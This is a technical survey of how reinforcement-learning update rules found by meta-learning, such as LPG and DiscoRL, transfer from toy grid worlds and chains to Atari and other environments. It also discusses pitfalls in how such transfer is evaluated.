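# Out-of-distribution transfer of automatically discovered reinforcement-learning update rules

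## What does it mean for a discovered update rule to transfer?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward from an environment such as a maze or a video game. The agent's update rule is the procedure that turns its experience into changes to its parameters, the numbers (usually neural network weights) that determine how it acts. Researchers have written most update rules by hand. A discovered rule comes from an automated process that tries a rule out on many agents in many environments and improves it according to how well those agents perform.

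In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) presented Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), which they regard as the first complete rule of this kind. They discovered it on toy environments and then ran it on Atari games. Its successor, DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), was discovered on full-scale games. Discovery measures a rule only on environments chosen for that purpose, but later users will want to apply it to others. The rule transfers if it still trains good agents in those other environments. Published results differ in what they count as a good agent and in which other environments they test.

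### Agents and hand-designed rules

An agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects over an episode (one play of a game, say), usually with later rewards counting for a little less than earlier ones. A value function estimates the return still to come from a given state. An agent can train that estimate by waiting for the episode to end and comparing the estimate with the return that actually followed. It can also bootstrap, which means moving the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn before the episode ends, but the estimates it learns from may be wrong.

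Three hand-designed algorithms are often used as baselines. A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy alongside a value function, and makes an action more likely when the return is higher than the value function estimated and less likely when it is lower. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is similar but clips its objective to discourage any one batch of experience from moving the policy far. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the value of every action, bootstraps those estimates, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate instead of learning a separate policy. It also trains repeatedly on past experience stored in a replay buffer.

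In all three, people decided what the agent should predict. Agents trained with LPG or DiscoRL also output a prediction vector, a set of numbers with no preset meaning, and the discovered rule supplies its targets.

### Two nested loops

Discovering an update rule involves two nested learning loops. In the inner loop, an agent starts from random parameters, then repeatedly acts and uses the rule to update its parameters until its lifetime ends. The outer loop, called meta-training, adjusts the rule's own parameters according to how well the agents did. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learning learns a policy, whereas meta-reinforcement learning learns the algorithm that outputs the policy. They add that human effort shifts to building the training environments and choosing the form of the rule. Those two choices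 are also the most likely reasons a rule transfers well or badly.

In meta-training for LPG, Oh and colleagues look for the η that makes the following average as large as possible:

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E},\,\theta_0}\big[\,G(\eta, \mathcal{E}, \theta_0)\,\big]$$

Here 𝔼 denotes the average, η the parameters of the rule, 𝓔 an environment drawn from the training distribution p(𝓔), and θ₀ the initial parameters of an agent. G is the agent's expected return at the end of its lifetime, after N updates have changed its parameters from θ₀ to θ_N. The chosen rule is the one that produces agents with the highest final return, averaged over environments and initial parameters. No term in the expression refers to environments outside p(𝓔), so any transfer to them is a by-product.

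In practice the search does not quite maximise this quantity either. LPG improves η by meta-gradients, derivatives of the agents' performance with respect to η, which are computed by tracing back through the agents' own updates. Memory limits how far back this can go. LPG's window was five updates, while a grid-world lifetime lasted at least 3 million steps, or over 2,000 updates at 1,280 steps per update. Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, call the resulting objective myopic because it favours rules that improve performance within a few updates. They instead use evolution strategies, which perturb the rule's parameters at random, run whole lifetimes with each perturbed version, and move towards the versions that scored well. Memory use does not grow with the length of the lifetime, so the score can be the return at the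 end of it.

In meta-testing, which follows meta-training, the experimenter freezes η and uses the rule to train new agents, usually in environments that were not used for discovery.

### A rule and a policy transfer differently

Suppose an agent has learned to leave a maze by turning left at the second junction. Transferring its policy means putting the same trained agent into another maze, where a left turn may lead into a wall. To transfer the update rule, we instead use it to train a new agent, with random parameters, in the second maze. The new agent starts with no tendency to turn left, because only the rule's way of turning experience into parameter changes carries over. The rule can transfer perfectly well even if the new agent needs as many steps to learn as the old agent needed in the first maze.

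LPG is an extreme case. In most of its training environments, the agent was a lookup table with one entry per state. Such a table could not be reused in an Atari game, but the update rule that filled it in could also train an Atari agent.

The term "zero-shot" causes some confusion here because the agent may still train for millions of steps in the new environment. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for LPG's transfer to unseen domains, to mean that the update rule is not retrained. Much of meta-reinforcement learning pursues a different goal, which Beck and colleagues call few-shot, where an agent masters a new task from a familiar distribution within a handful of episodes. Discovered update rules belong to the many-shot branch, which aims for a general-purpose algorithm, so success at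 fast adaptation is weak evidence about them.

### Kinds of shift

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish generalisation, meaning performance on new tasks from the training distribution, from out-of-distribution performance, meaning performance on tasks from a different distribution. The mildest test of an update rule is a new level from the training distribution, such as a grid-world layout that the same generator did not produce during meta-training. The other changes below move further from the training conditions.

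| What changes | Example | Why it can matter to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Another layout from the same grid-world generator | The rule may fit peculiarities of the layouts used in discovery |
| Domain | Grid worlds to Atari games | The new games may pose learning problems that discovery never contained |
| Observations or actions | A state number to a screen image; 4 actions to 18 | With more actions, the probability of any one of them starts lower, and that probability is often an input to the rule |
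| Agent network | A lookup table to a deep network | The same targets produce different parameter changes |
| Lifetime | One million steps to four million | A pace of learning that suits a short lifetime may be wrong for a long one |
| Reward scale | Rewards of 1 to rewards of 1,000 | Rewards enter the rule as plain numbers, now far outside the range met in discovery |

These shifts usually occur together. Going from a grid world to Atari can change every row of the table at once, so a good result is evidence of robustness to the combined shift, but if the rule does badly, it is hard to tell which change was responsible. The DiscoRL evaluation also combines shifts. Oh and colleagues report good performance with radically different observations and actions, and with agents that have many more parameters and much more data than those used in discovery.

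In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) separate such bundles into five components of the interaction that can change: the starting states, the observations, the way the agent's chosen actions take effect, the dynamics of the environment, and the rewards. In their grid-world experiments, the ranking of DQN, A2C and PPO depended on which component they changed, and they conclude that robustness to one shift does not establish robustness to another. These algorithms were designed by hand, but there is no obvious reason why discovered rules would be different.

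They also distinguish changes by when they occur. An environment may differ from the training environments from the start, or it may change while the agent is still learning, as when a game's controls reverse halfway through the agent's lifetime. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested Disco103, the publicly released DiscoRL rule, on the second kind of change and, in a separate test, multiplied its rewards by factors from a thousandth to a thousand.

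### How to score transfer

Points in one game are not worth the same as points in another, so researchers rescale them. The usual choice for Atari is the human-normalised score, which *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{S_A - S_R}{|S_H - S_R|}$$

where S_A is the agent's score, S_R that of random play and S_H that of a human player. Zero means no better than random and 1 means human level. Rescaling makes averages possible, though it does not make the games equivalent. Hoppmann and Scholz point out that reward functions can encode quite different objectives, and that normalising them does not remove this difference.

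A few games can distort an average across games because agents score many times the human level on them. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) lists Breakout, Boxing and Krull as easy games that would otherwise inflate the mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the runs from all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For example, the invented scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 40 have a mean of about 5.3, which suggests an agent far beyond human ability, but their IQM is 0.4. The median, 0.35, also resists the outlier, but an algorithm can score zero on nearly half the games without changing it.

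The IQM is also limited as a measure of transfer because it discards the lowest-scoring quarter of runs. It doesn't reflect how badly a rule fails on those runs, which may be the ones in the least familiar games. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each possible value, which includes these failures.

A score also has to be compared with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that on some game random play earns 100 points, a human 1,100, and an agent trained by DQN 900. An agent trained by the rule earns 110 before discovery, when the rule's own parameters are still random, and 400 after discovery. The human-normalised scores are then 0.01 for the untrained rule, 0.30 for the discovered rule and 0.80 for DQN. Discovery is a success compared with the untrained rule, whose agent learned almost nothing,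 but a failure compared with DQN, because the discovered rule scores well under half as much.

Both verdicts are valid. The untrained rule has the same architecture as the discovered one and trains the same kind of agent, so the difference between their results isolates what discovery contributed. The comparison with DQN helps determine whether the rule is worth using. Jackson and colleagues quantify this second kind of comparison as algorithmic regret, which is the final return of an agent trained by a hand-designed algorithm minus that of an agent trained by the learned rule on the same level. With DQN as the hand-designed algorithm, the regret in the invented game is 500 points. Their method uses algorithmic regret to choose levels for meta-training.

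*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports a result close to the invented case. It discovered a rule on sixteen randomly generated games and tested it on those and ten others. The rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games but lost to DQN on 25. The low baseline explains part of the contrast. On the games used for discovery, the untrained rule's average score was within 0.01 of random play, on a scale where random play is 0 and DQN is 1, so almost any learning would have beaten it.

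The result also depends on when it is measured. On Acrobot, where the agent must swing a jointed pendulum up to a target height, Gaspard's agents had a mean return of −499 after 500,000 steps, which is near-total failure, and −227 after 4 million, by which time four of the five had learned to reach the goal. DQN had already reached −88 at 500,000 steps. The rule can learn the task, though slowly and not in every run, but a short test would have suggested that it could not.

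### What can flatter a score

Even when the update rule is frozen, someone must still choose the agent's hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and the natural place to choose them is the test environment. Oh and colleagues chose both the best version of LPG and its hyperparameters by performance on Breakout and Boxing, then used them on all 57 Atari games. Those two games cannot add much to the total directly, but the experiment tested a rule that was discovered without Atari and then selected and tuned on Atari games. The test was therefore not blind, although the comparison with hand-designed algorithms is fairer than it may look, because they usually get such tuning too.

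Some papers separate selection from evaluation more strictly. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) selects the language-model-proposed algorithm that does best in the training environments, and only then evaluates it. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes a sweep of 432 runs over learning rates and entropy settings, with one set of runs for choosing the settings and a separate set for confirming them. On the confirmation runs, tuning changed Disco103's results by about 0.001 in one environment and 0.016 in another, both indistinguishable from zero. For MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO, the estimated gains were 0.06 and 0.12, although only the smaller was clearly above zero. Leaving the baseline at its default settings can therefore make a discovered rule look better by comparison, as tuning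 the rule can.

Other mismatches with the baseline have the same effect. In Luo's test with reversed controls, Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, scoring 0.516 higher on a measure of performance after the reversal, but DQN's replay buffer had a different capacity. When the capacities matched, DQN scored 0.090 higher.

Some papers report the highest score an agent reached at any time in training, or the best of several runs, while others report the score at the end. Agarwal and colleagues re-evaluated an Atari algorithm called DER under the protocol used for a rival algorithm, CURL, which involved such a maximum. DER scored far above CURL's published results, even though CURL had been considered the better of the two. With discovered rules, researchers can select the best result in two ways, by choosing the best moment in an agent's lifetime and the best checkpoint, or saved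 version, of the rule.

Readers can easily mistake the number of agents trained for the number of discovery runs. Gaspard trained five agents on each human-designed game, and their scores varied a good deal. On Space Invaders, three scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored only 19 and 34. All five used the same rule, which came from a single discovery run. Training more agents would have given a better estimate of how good that rule is, but it wouldn't have shown whether a second discovery run would produce a comparable one, as Gaspard acknowledges. Jackson and colleagues did address this question in their tests of how rules perform over different lifetimes, where they averaged over five meta-training seeds as well as 128 meta-testing seeds. Few other researchers have the resources to do this for rules discovered on large games.

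Finally, the test games may also have been used to discover the rule. Disco57, the earlier DiscoRL rule, was discovered on the 57 standard Atari games, so its Atari scores measure how well discovery worked. Evidence of transfer has to come from elsewhere, such as ProcGen, a suite of games with randomly generated levels. Oh and colleagues then added ProcGen and the three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30 to the discovery set to make Disco103. A ProcGen score for Disco103 is therefore not evidence of transfer to a new domain, and they tested it on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban instead. The overlap can also be partial, as when Gaspard ran Disco103 on four Atari games from its discovery set but had the agents read the console's memory instead of the screen.

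## How did a rule learned on grid worlds come to work on Atari?

LPG mostly avoids the problem of overlapping games. Oh and colleagues discovered it on 15 toy environments, none of them much like a video game, and then used it to train agents on 57 Atari games. The agents scored above human level on 14 of them. Earlier discovered rules had transferred only to tasks much more similar to those they were discovered on. MetaGenRL, the most general of them, was discovered on a few simulated robot-control tasks and worked on others in the same simulator. It relied on an ordinary value function, whereas LPG's discovery process also had to determine what the agent should predict.

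The form of the rule explains why it can run on an Atari game at all. Its good performance on some games is harder to explain, because the training environments, the form of the rule and some decisions at test time may all have contributed.

### What the rule receives and returns

In each state s, an LPG agent outputs a policy, π_θ(a|s), and a prediction vector, y_θ(s), of 30 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The agent plays for 20 steps, and the rule then receives six inputs for each step. The first three are the reward, a marker for whether the episode ended, and the discount factor γ, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. The fourth is the probability the agent gave to the action it took, and the last two are the prediction vectors for the current and next states. A small network compresses each vector to a single number, so the core of the rule works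 with six numbers per step.

That core is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. LPG's LSTM processes the 20 steps backwards because an action's consequences come after it. At step 5, its memory can already hold information about steps 6 to 20. Hand-designed algorithms do something similar when they add up the rewards that followed an action. Oh and colleagues also clear the memory between episodes. In a preliminary experiment, this improved performance on new environments, they think because it makes patterns specific to one environment harder to exploit.

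For each step the rule returns two targets. The first, π̂, is a single number for how strongly the agent should favour or avoid the action it took. The second, ŷ, is a set of 30 numbers that the agent should have predicted in that state. The agent's parameters then move in this direction:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\hat{\pi} \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat{y})\,\big]$$

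In the first term, ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) is the direction that makes the chosen action more probable. A π̂ of 2 gives a step twice as large in that direction as a π̂ of 1, and a negative π̂ gives a step in the opposite direction. In the second term, D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Reducing it brings the agent's prediction closer to ŷ, and α_y sets the weight of this term.

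A2C's update rule has nearly the same form as LPG's. Its π̂ is the return minus the estimated value, and it has a value estimate where LPG has the prediction vector. Jackson and colleagues point out that LPG's form can represent A2C but not PPO, because it lacks PPO's clipping and its repeated passes over small batches of data. The space searched to find LPG therefore already contained an algorithm known to work on Atari, which may explain some of the transfer. Other discovered rules have quite different structural limits.

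### Why the same rule fits any environment

The agent's own table or network turns a state number or a screen image into a policy and a prediction vector, and the rule works only with those. The rule's inputs include neither the observation nor the identity of the action.

Suppose an Atari agent moves the joystick left, an action to which it had given a probability of 0.1, and then gets a reward. The rule receives the probability and the reward but not what was on the screen or which action was taken, so it cannot learn to favour going left. It outputs a value, π̂, and ordinary backpropagation then determines which network weights to change to make that action more likely on that screen. In a lookup table, the same π̂ would change the entries for a single state. Oh and colleagues say that this design lets the rule apply to entirely different environments and prevents overfitting.

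The design prevents the rule from directly using what a state looks like. For example, the rule could not encourage the agent to visit unfamiliar places unless the prediction vector carried information about which places were unfamiliar. Jackson and colleagues mention that, besides value, the vector could encode information such as how often the agent has visited a state.

The change from toy environments to Atari is also smaller for the rule than for the agent. The predictions lie between 0 and 1 in both settings, and Oh and colleagues used 20-step batches in both. Their discount factor for Atari, 0.995, was one of the two they had used in discovery. Many of the grid worlds had 18 actions, as the full Atari controls do, so an untrained agent's action probabilities start at about 1/18 in both. Rewards can differ more. They were +1, −1 or zero in all the toy environments, whereas an Atari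 game can award hundreds of points at a time unless someone rescales them.

### How discovery shaped the rule

Meta-training ran 960 agents at a time, all learning with the same rule. Each agent had its own environment and played 64 copies of it at once. Discovery took about ten billion steps of play and roughly 24 hours on a 16-core TPU, Google's chip for neural networks.

The agents update themselves five times with the current rule, and the meta-gradient goes back through only those five updates. The outer loop then adjusts η, the rule's parameters, using the returns the updated agents earn.

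π̂ changes the policy directly, so its effect on returns is easy to trace, but ŷ acts indirectly. In a lookup-table agent, a different ŷ at one update changes only the agent's predictions. The rule takes these as inputs at a later update, where they can alter π̂ and so change the policy. With a window of one update, returns would therefore carry no information about which ŷ was better. Even with a window of five, the search has a circular problem at the start. Using the predictions doesn't improve returns until they contain useful information, and returns don't favor a ŷ that adds such information until the rule uses the predictions.

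Oh and colleagues found this search unstable and added four terms to the meta-gradient to steady it. Written for a window of K updates, the change to the rule is:

$$\Delta\eta \propto \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E},\,\theta_0}\big[\,G\,\nabla_\eta \log \pi_{\theta_K}(a|s) + \nabla_\eta \Omega\,\big]$$

The first term raises the probability of actions that led to a high return G, but it does so by adjusting the rule instead of the agent. The second contains the four additions:

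$$\Omega = \beta_0 \mathcal{H}(\pi_{\theta_K}) + \beta_1 \mathcal{H}(y_{\theta_K}) - \beta_2\,\hat{\pi}^2 - \beta_3 \sum_i \hat{y}_i^{\,2}$$

The two 𝓗 terms favour high entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, which discourages rules that make the policy or the predictions too certain. The last two terms penalise large targets, which keeps the updates from being too aggressive. The β coefficients set the weight of each term. All four terms shape the rule during discovery but are not part of the agent's own update. A rule discovered with them should still produce moderate updates after discovery ends.

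The first of these equations is simplified, because Oh and colleagues computed the term containing G with A2C, training value functions to make the meta-gradient less noisy. LPG never had access to those value functions, although they were used in discovering it.

Differences between the environments caused another problem. If the learning rate were too high for agents in environment A and too low for agents in environment B, the best rule for A would produce small values of π̂ and the best rule for B large ones. The two environments would then push η in opposite directions merely to compensate for unsuitable learning rates. Choosing the rates in advance would not solve this, because the right ones depend on the rule, which keeps changing.

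The solution was a bandit, a simple algorithm that learns from repeated trials which of several options pays best. At the start of each lifetime it picks the agent's hyperparameters α, namely the learning rate and the prediction weight α_y, with probability

$$p(\alpha) \propto e^{\,u(\alpha)/\tau}, \qquad u(\alpha) = R(\alpha) + \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{N(\alpha)}}$$

R is the average final return over the last ten lifetimes that used those settings in the agent's environment, and N is the number of lifetimes that have used them. The constants were ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1. If two settings have had the same number of trials and one returns 0.1 more on average, the bandit picks it about 2.7 times as often. The ρ term raises the probability of settings with few trials, so a setting with one trial is about six times as likely to be picked as an equally good one with a hundred. Every environment ends up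 with hyperparameters that suit it, and the meta-gradients conflict less.

Oh and colleagues tested these additions by removing them. Discovery tended to become very unstable without the entropy term for predictions, without the penalties on large targets, or with fixed hyperparameters in place of the bandit. The same happened when the prediction vector was 30 unrestricted numbers instead of a probability distribution. They measured average return on the 15 training environments, so these tests show what it takes to discover a good rule, but not which components help it transfer.

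### Fifteen toy environments

The training environments come from three domains, each with five variants. In the grid worlds, the agent moves around a small board and collects objects worth +1 or −1. Some objects can end the episode, and most reappear after a while. In a delayed chain, the agent chooses between two actions at every step, but only its first choice affects the final reward.

| Domain | Variant | Board size or chain length | Sources of reward | Longest episode (steps) |
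|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular grid world | Dense | 11 × 11 | Two objects worth +1, two worth −1 | 500 |
| | Sparse | 13 × 13 | One +1, one −1; either ends the episode | 50 |
| | Long horizon | 11 × 11 | Two +1, two −1 | 1,000 |
| | Longer horizon | 7 × 9 | Two +1, five −1 | 2,000 |
| | Long dense | 11 × 11 | Four +1 | 2,000 |
| Random grid world | Dense | 11 × 11 | Two +1, two −1 | 500 |
| | Long horizon | 11 × 11 | Two +1, two −1 | 1,000 |
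| | Small | 5 × 7 | Two +1, two −1 | 500 |
| | Small sparse | 5 × 7 | One +1, two −1; any of them ends the episode | 50 |
| | Very dense | 11 × 11 | One +1, which reappears at once | 2,000 |
| Delayed chain | Short | 5 to 30 steps | +1 or −1 at the end | 30 |
| | Short, noisy | 5 to 30 steps | The same, plus random rewards on the way | 30 |
| | Long | 5 to 50 steps | +1 or −1 at the end | 50 |
| | Long, noisy | 5 to 50 steps | The same, plus random rewards on the way | 50 |
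| | Distractor | 5 to 30 steps | +1 or −1 at the end | 30 |

In tabular grid worlds, the objects stay in the same places for the agent's whole lifetime, so there are few enough states for the agent to be a lookup table. Random grid worlds place the objects afresh in every episode, which produces far too many states for a table, so the agent is a small neural network. The distractor chain also needs a network, because the agent observes two relevant bits and 20 random ones. The agent is a lookup table in the other four chains, so nine of the 15 environments use a table.

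Oh and colleagues designed the set to capture basic difficulties of reinforcement learning: delayed rewards, noisy rewards and long-term credit assignment (working out which earlier action deserves credit for a later reward). In the "long dense" grid world, for example, a collected object has a 0.5% chance of reappearing at each step, so it takes 200 steps on average to return. A good agent has to travel between distant objects instead of waiting beside one.

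### When the reward falls outside the window

The rule processes 20 steps at a time. A rule that only added up the rewards within each batch would fail completely in a long chain, but it would do fairly well in a grid world with plenty of objects, where many actions lead to rewards within a few steps.

In a 40-step chain without noise, the first state shows the agent which version of the chain it is in, and therefore which of the two actions is correct. Only this first action affects the reward of +1 or −1 that the agent receives at step 40. The rule processes steps 1 to 20 in one update and steps 21 to 40 in the next, so the decisive action and its reward fall in different batches. Every reward in the first batch is zero whichever action the agent took, so adding up rewards within a batch cannot connect the action to its reward.

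The prediction vector can connect them, as follows:

1. When the rule processes steps 21 to 40, its LSTM starts from the reward at step 40 and carries that information back to step 21. The rule can then set ŷ to one pattern (call it G) in states that led to +1, and to another (call it B) in states that led to −1. The agent's predictions in those states move towards G or B.
2. In a later episode the agent makes its first choice and plays on to step 20. The next state is the one at step 21, where the agent's prediction already leans towards G or B. That prediction is among the inputs for step 20, which the LSTM reads first.
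3. The LSTM carries this information back to step 1. The rule returns a positive π̂ for the first action if the prediction resembled G and a negative π̂ if it resembled B.

This is bootstrapping, because the prediction at step 21 stands in for a reward that is still 20 steps away. LPG's design doesn't specify G and B, which can be any two distinguishable patterns as long as the rule treats them consistently when setting targets and reading predictions. A chain of 50 steps takes one more stage, in which the information passes from the third batch to the second and then to the first.

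If all lengths are equally likely, chains longer than 20 steps make up 38% of the short chains in the training set and 65% of the long ones. Many chains of 20 steps or fewer will also span two batches. The noisy variants penalise another shortcut, crediting the first action with whatever rewards come soon after it. If every intermediate state of a 40-step chain gives a random reward of +1 or −1, the sum of those rewards is typically about 6 away from zero, while the first action changes the return by only 2.

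The chains may also have been useful partly because they suit the five-update limit on the meta-gradient, though this is a conjecture. Five updates cover 100 steps of play in each copy of the environment, enough for at least two passes through even a 50-step chain. The delay is too long for a single update to bridge, but several updates together can bridge it soon enough for the benefit to affect the meta-gradient. In a grid world where the payoff comes hundreds of steps later, much of the benefit would come after the five updates had ended.

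### What the predictions came to contain

On most of the 15 training environments, agents trained by LPG did better than agents trained by A2C, the hand-designed algorithm that supplied the meta-gradient used to discover LPG.

Oh and colleagues attribute this mainly to LPG discovering what to predict as part of the rule. They compared LPG with a variant called LPG-V, which discovers only π̂ and keeps an ordinary value function trained with TD(λ), a standard bootstrapping method. Discovery of LPG-V was stable even without the extra terms in the meta-gradient, but the resulting rule was much worse than LPG and not clearly better than A2C.

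One experiment tested what LPG's predictions represent by freezing an agent's policy in a grid world and letting the rule update only the predictions. Some of the 30 numbers in each prediction became large near objects worth +1, and the high values then spread to neighbouring states, much as true values do.

A second test measured how much information LPG's predictions held. LPG generated prediction vectors in many grid worlds with a discount factor of 0.995, and a small network learned to recover the true value of each state from its vector. On ten grid worlds it had not seen, the network's estimates were almost as accurate as those from TD(λ), which learns values directly. The test also covered values at lower discount factors, down to 0.9. A reward 20 steps away keeps about 90% of its worth at 0.995 but only 12% at 0.9, so values at lower factors depend mostly on nearby rewards. These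 values could still be recovered accurately from LPG's vectors, but not from the single number TD(λ) produces, which did not contain enough information.

That comparison favours a vector of 30 numbers over a single one almost by construction. It also measures what another network can extract from the vector, which may be more than LPG uses, because LPG reduces each vector to one number before passing it to its LSTM. The test still shows that the vectors contain values, even though no part of the objective required them.

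TD learning with a lookup table has a mathematical guarantee that its estimates converge. LPG has no such guarantee, and its predictions could in principle cycle for ever or diverge. Oh and colleagues started pairs of predictions from different random values and let the rule update both. The two became almost identical on average across 128 grid worlds. This is encouraging for transfer, because a rule whose predictions depended on their starting values would be unreliable in any environment, but the result may not hold for deep networks playing Atari.

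A conference reviewer of Oh and colleagues' paper doubted that the rule had discovered much that was new. The reviewer argued that a rule with rewards, terminations and its own earlier predictions as inputs may almost inevitably make the prediction roughly a value function. On that view, LPG is closer to a rediscovery of reinforcement learning than to an alternative. The reviewer also suspected that LPG-V might have done better if it had been tuned as carefully as LPG.

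The first objection weakens the claim to novelty but makes the transfer easier to explain. Value functions and bootstrapping work in both grid worlds and Atari games, so a rule that uses something similar has a good chance of working in both. The second objection concerns how much the free choice of predictions contributed. If a better-tuned LPG-V had matched LPG, LPG's success would be due to other parts of its design.

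### The Atari results

For Atari, Oh and colleagues replaced the lookup tables with a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, and trained agents for 200 million frames per game, with three runs each. The discovery process had not used images or an agent network of that size. The agents scored above human level on 14 of the 57 games.

Overall, however, LPG did worse than A2C. It beat A2C on a few games, including Tutankham, but lost on others, learning slowly on Breakout and settling too early on a mediocre policy on Yars' Revenge. Oh and colleagues infer from these mixed results that LPG specialises in certain kinds of problem and is not simply a weaker A2C. Their learning curves are compatible with that view but do not show what the winning games have in common, so we cannot use them to predict which other games LPG would win.

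The Atari tests also used the discovered rule with a hand-designed addition. Oh and colleagues found that subtracting a baseline from π̂ slightly improved the results, so they replaced π̂ with π̂ − f_θ(s) in the first term of the agent's update. The agent learns f_θ(s) as an estimate of the π̂ it usually receives in state s, whatever the action, through an extra term that penalises the squared difference between the two. An action then becomes more likely only if its π̂ is higher than usual for that state. This resembles the way A2C subtracts a value estimate from the return. They reported only a small gain, so the baseline is unlikely to explain the transfer.

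Oh and colleagues also had to choose the agents' hyperparameters by hand. The bandit learns from many lifetimes in the same environment, so it cannot help someone train one agent on a new game. They instead chose among three learning rates and three values of α_y using the two selection games, Breakout and Boxing. LPG still learned slowly on Breakout, even though that game was used for the selection.

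During discovery, a bandit chose hyperparameters to suit each environment, and the search optimised the rule under those conditions. On Atari, one pair of values had to serve dozens of very different games. Some of LPG's failures there may therefore come from poorly suited hyperparameters rather than from the rule itself. Tuning them separately for each game could have tested this.

### More environments, or different ones?

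To see how the training environments affected transfer, Oh and colleagues discovered rules on three sets of environments and counted the Atari games on which each rule's agents beat humans. The first set contained only the tabular grid worlds, the second added the random grid worlds, and the third added the delayed chains. The count rose as the sets grew. The figure also marks the counts for well-known hand-designed algorithms, including DQN, but the comparison is only rough because those algorithms used different networks and image preprocessing.

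They conclude from the figure that the kind of environment matters, because delayed chains "significantly improved the generalisation performance", and that the number matters too, because results improve quickly as the set grows. These conclusions point to different ways of finding a better rule. If kind matters more, researchers should look for a small, carefully designed set that covers the main difficulties of reinforcement learning, a possibility the paper raises. If number matters more, they should generate as many environments as they can and worry less about careful design.

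The figure cannot separate the effect of the number of environments from the effect of their kind, since each larger set also contains a new kind. The chains require bootstrapping across a long delay, but adding them also makes the set larger by five environments, and five more grid worlds might have helped just as much. The natural comparisons would have been a set of 15 grid worlds and a set of the same size with some of the grid worlds swapped for chains. Jackson and colleagues also argue that three sets are too few and that number and kind are confounded, and they went on to vary the two separately.

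The count includes only games on which the agents end above human level, which adds some uncertainty. A rule that raised scores on ten games from 20% to 90% of human performance would add nothing to the count, while raising one game from 95% to 105% would add a point. The count therefore can't show whether the chains improved scores slightly on many games or moved a few above human level.

The worked example gives a reason to expect the chains to help. They penalize a rule more directly for ignoring long delays than a grid world full of objects does, and Atari games often involve such delays. This makes it plausible that the kind of training environment explains the transfer, but doesn't show that it does.

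At first, few researchers outside DeepMind, where Oh and most of the team worked, could check this. Jackson and colleagues published the first complete open-source implementation of LPG in 2023. It can discover a rule in three hours on a single graphics processor, so university groups could run experiments with many different training sets. LPG has remained a standard test case, and Goldie and colleagues included it among the rules on which they compared discovery methods in 2025.

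## Does the number or the kind of training environments matter more?

In 2023, Jackson and colleagues varied the number and kind of training environments separately by discovering many versions of LPG, all with the same architecture but each on a different set of grid-world levels. More levels produced better rules, but a few well-chosen levels produced better rules than dozens of random ones. The researchers then built GROOVE (General RL Optimizers Obtained Via Environment Design), which selects training levels automatically while it discovers the rule.

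### One family of levels

Every training level came from a single generator, a more flexible version of the tabular grid worlds that Oh and colleagues used, and the agent was always a lookup table. The generator sets the grid size, the wall positions, the agent's starting point, the maximum episode length and the number of objects. Each object has its own position and reward, and its own probabilities of ending the episode and of reappearing after the agent collects it.

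Random sampling rarely produces levels that pose hard exploration or credit assignment problems. For example, walls make exploration hard if they form a maze with a long route to the object, but randomly scattered walls usually leave a short route.

Jackson and colleagues also left out LPG's hyperparameter bandit because this generator has too many possible levels for a bandit to learn the best settings for each. All agents in the grid worlds therefore used the same learning rate and prediction weight.

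Most of the tests used Min-Atar, a set of simplified Atari games. The agents had small neural networks and trained on Asterix, Breakout, Freeway and Space Invaders. Their combined returns are given relative to those of A2C.

### Random levels and handcrafted levels

To test the effect of number, Jackson and colleagues drew random sets of up to 1,024 levels and discovered rules on each, with five independent runs. All the sets came from the same distribution, so the mix of levels was the same on average regardless of set size. Return on Min-Atar rose with the number of levels, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlations for the separate games were 0.80 on Breakout, 0.78 on Space Invaders, 0.64 on Freeway and 0.30 on Asterix, and only the one for Asterix was not statistically significant.

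A correlation measures how consistently the return rose, but not by how much. Even with 1,024 levels, none of these rules achieved much more than half of A2C's return on the four games combined.

Random sampling also does not hold the kind of level completely fixed, so some of the benefit of larger sets may come from the kinds of level they contain. Suppose one level in a hundred is a real maze. A random set of five then has a 5% chance of containing a maze, a set of 64 has a 47% chance, and a set of 1,024 will almost certainly contain several. If training on mazes improves the rule in a way that training on other levels does not, larger sets will produce better rules even though their average level is no better.

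Jackson and colleagues tested more directly whether the kind of environment matters, using the five tabular grid worlds that Oh and colleagues designed by hand, with one board slightly enlarged. These grid worlds emphasise chance and credit assignment.

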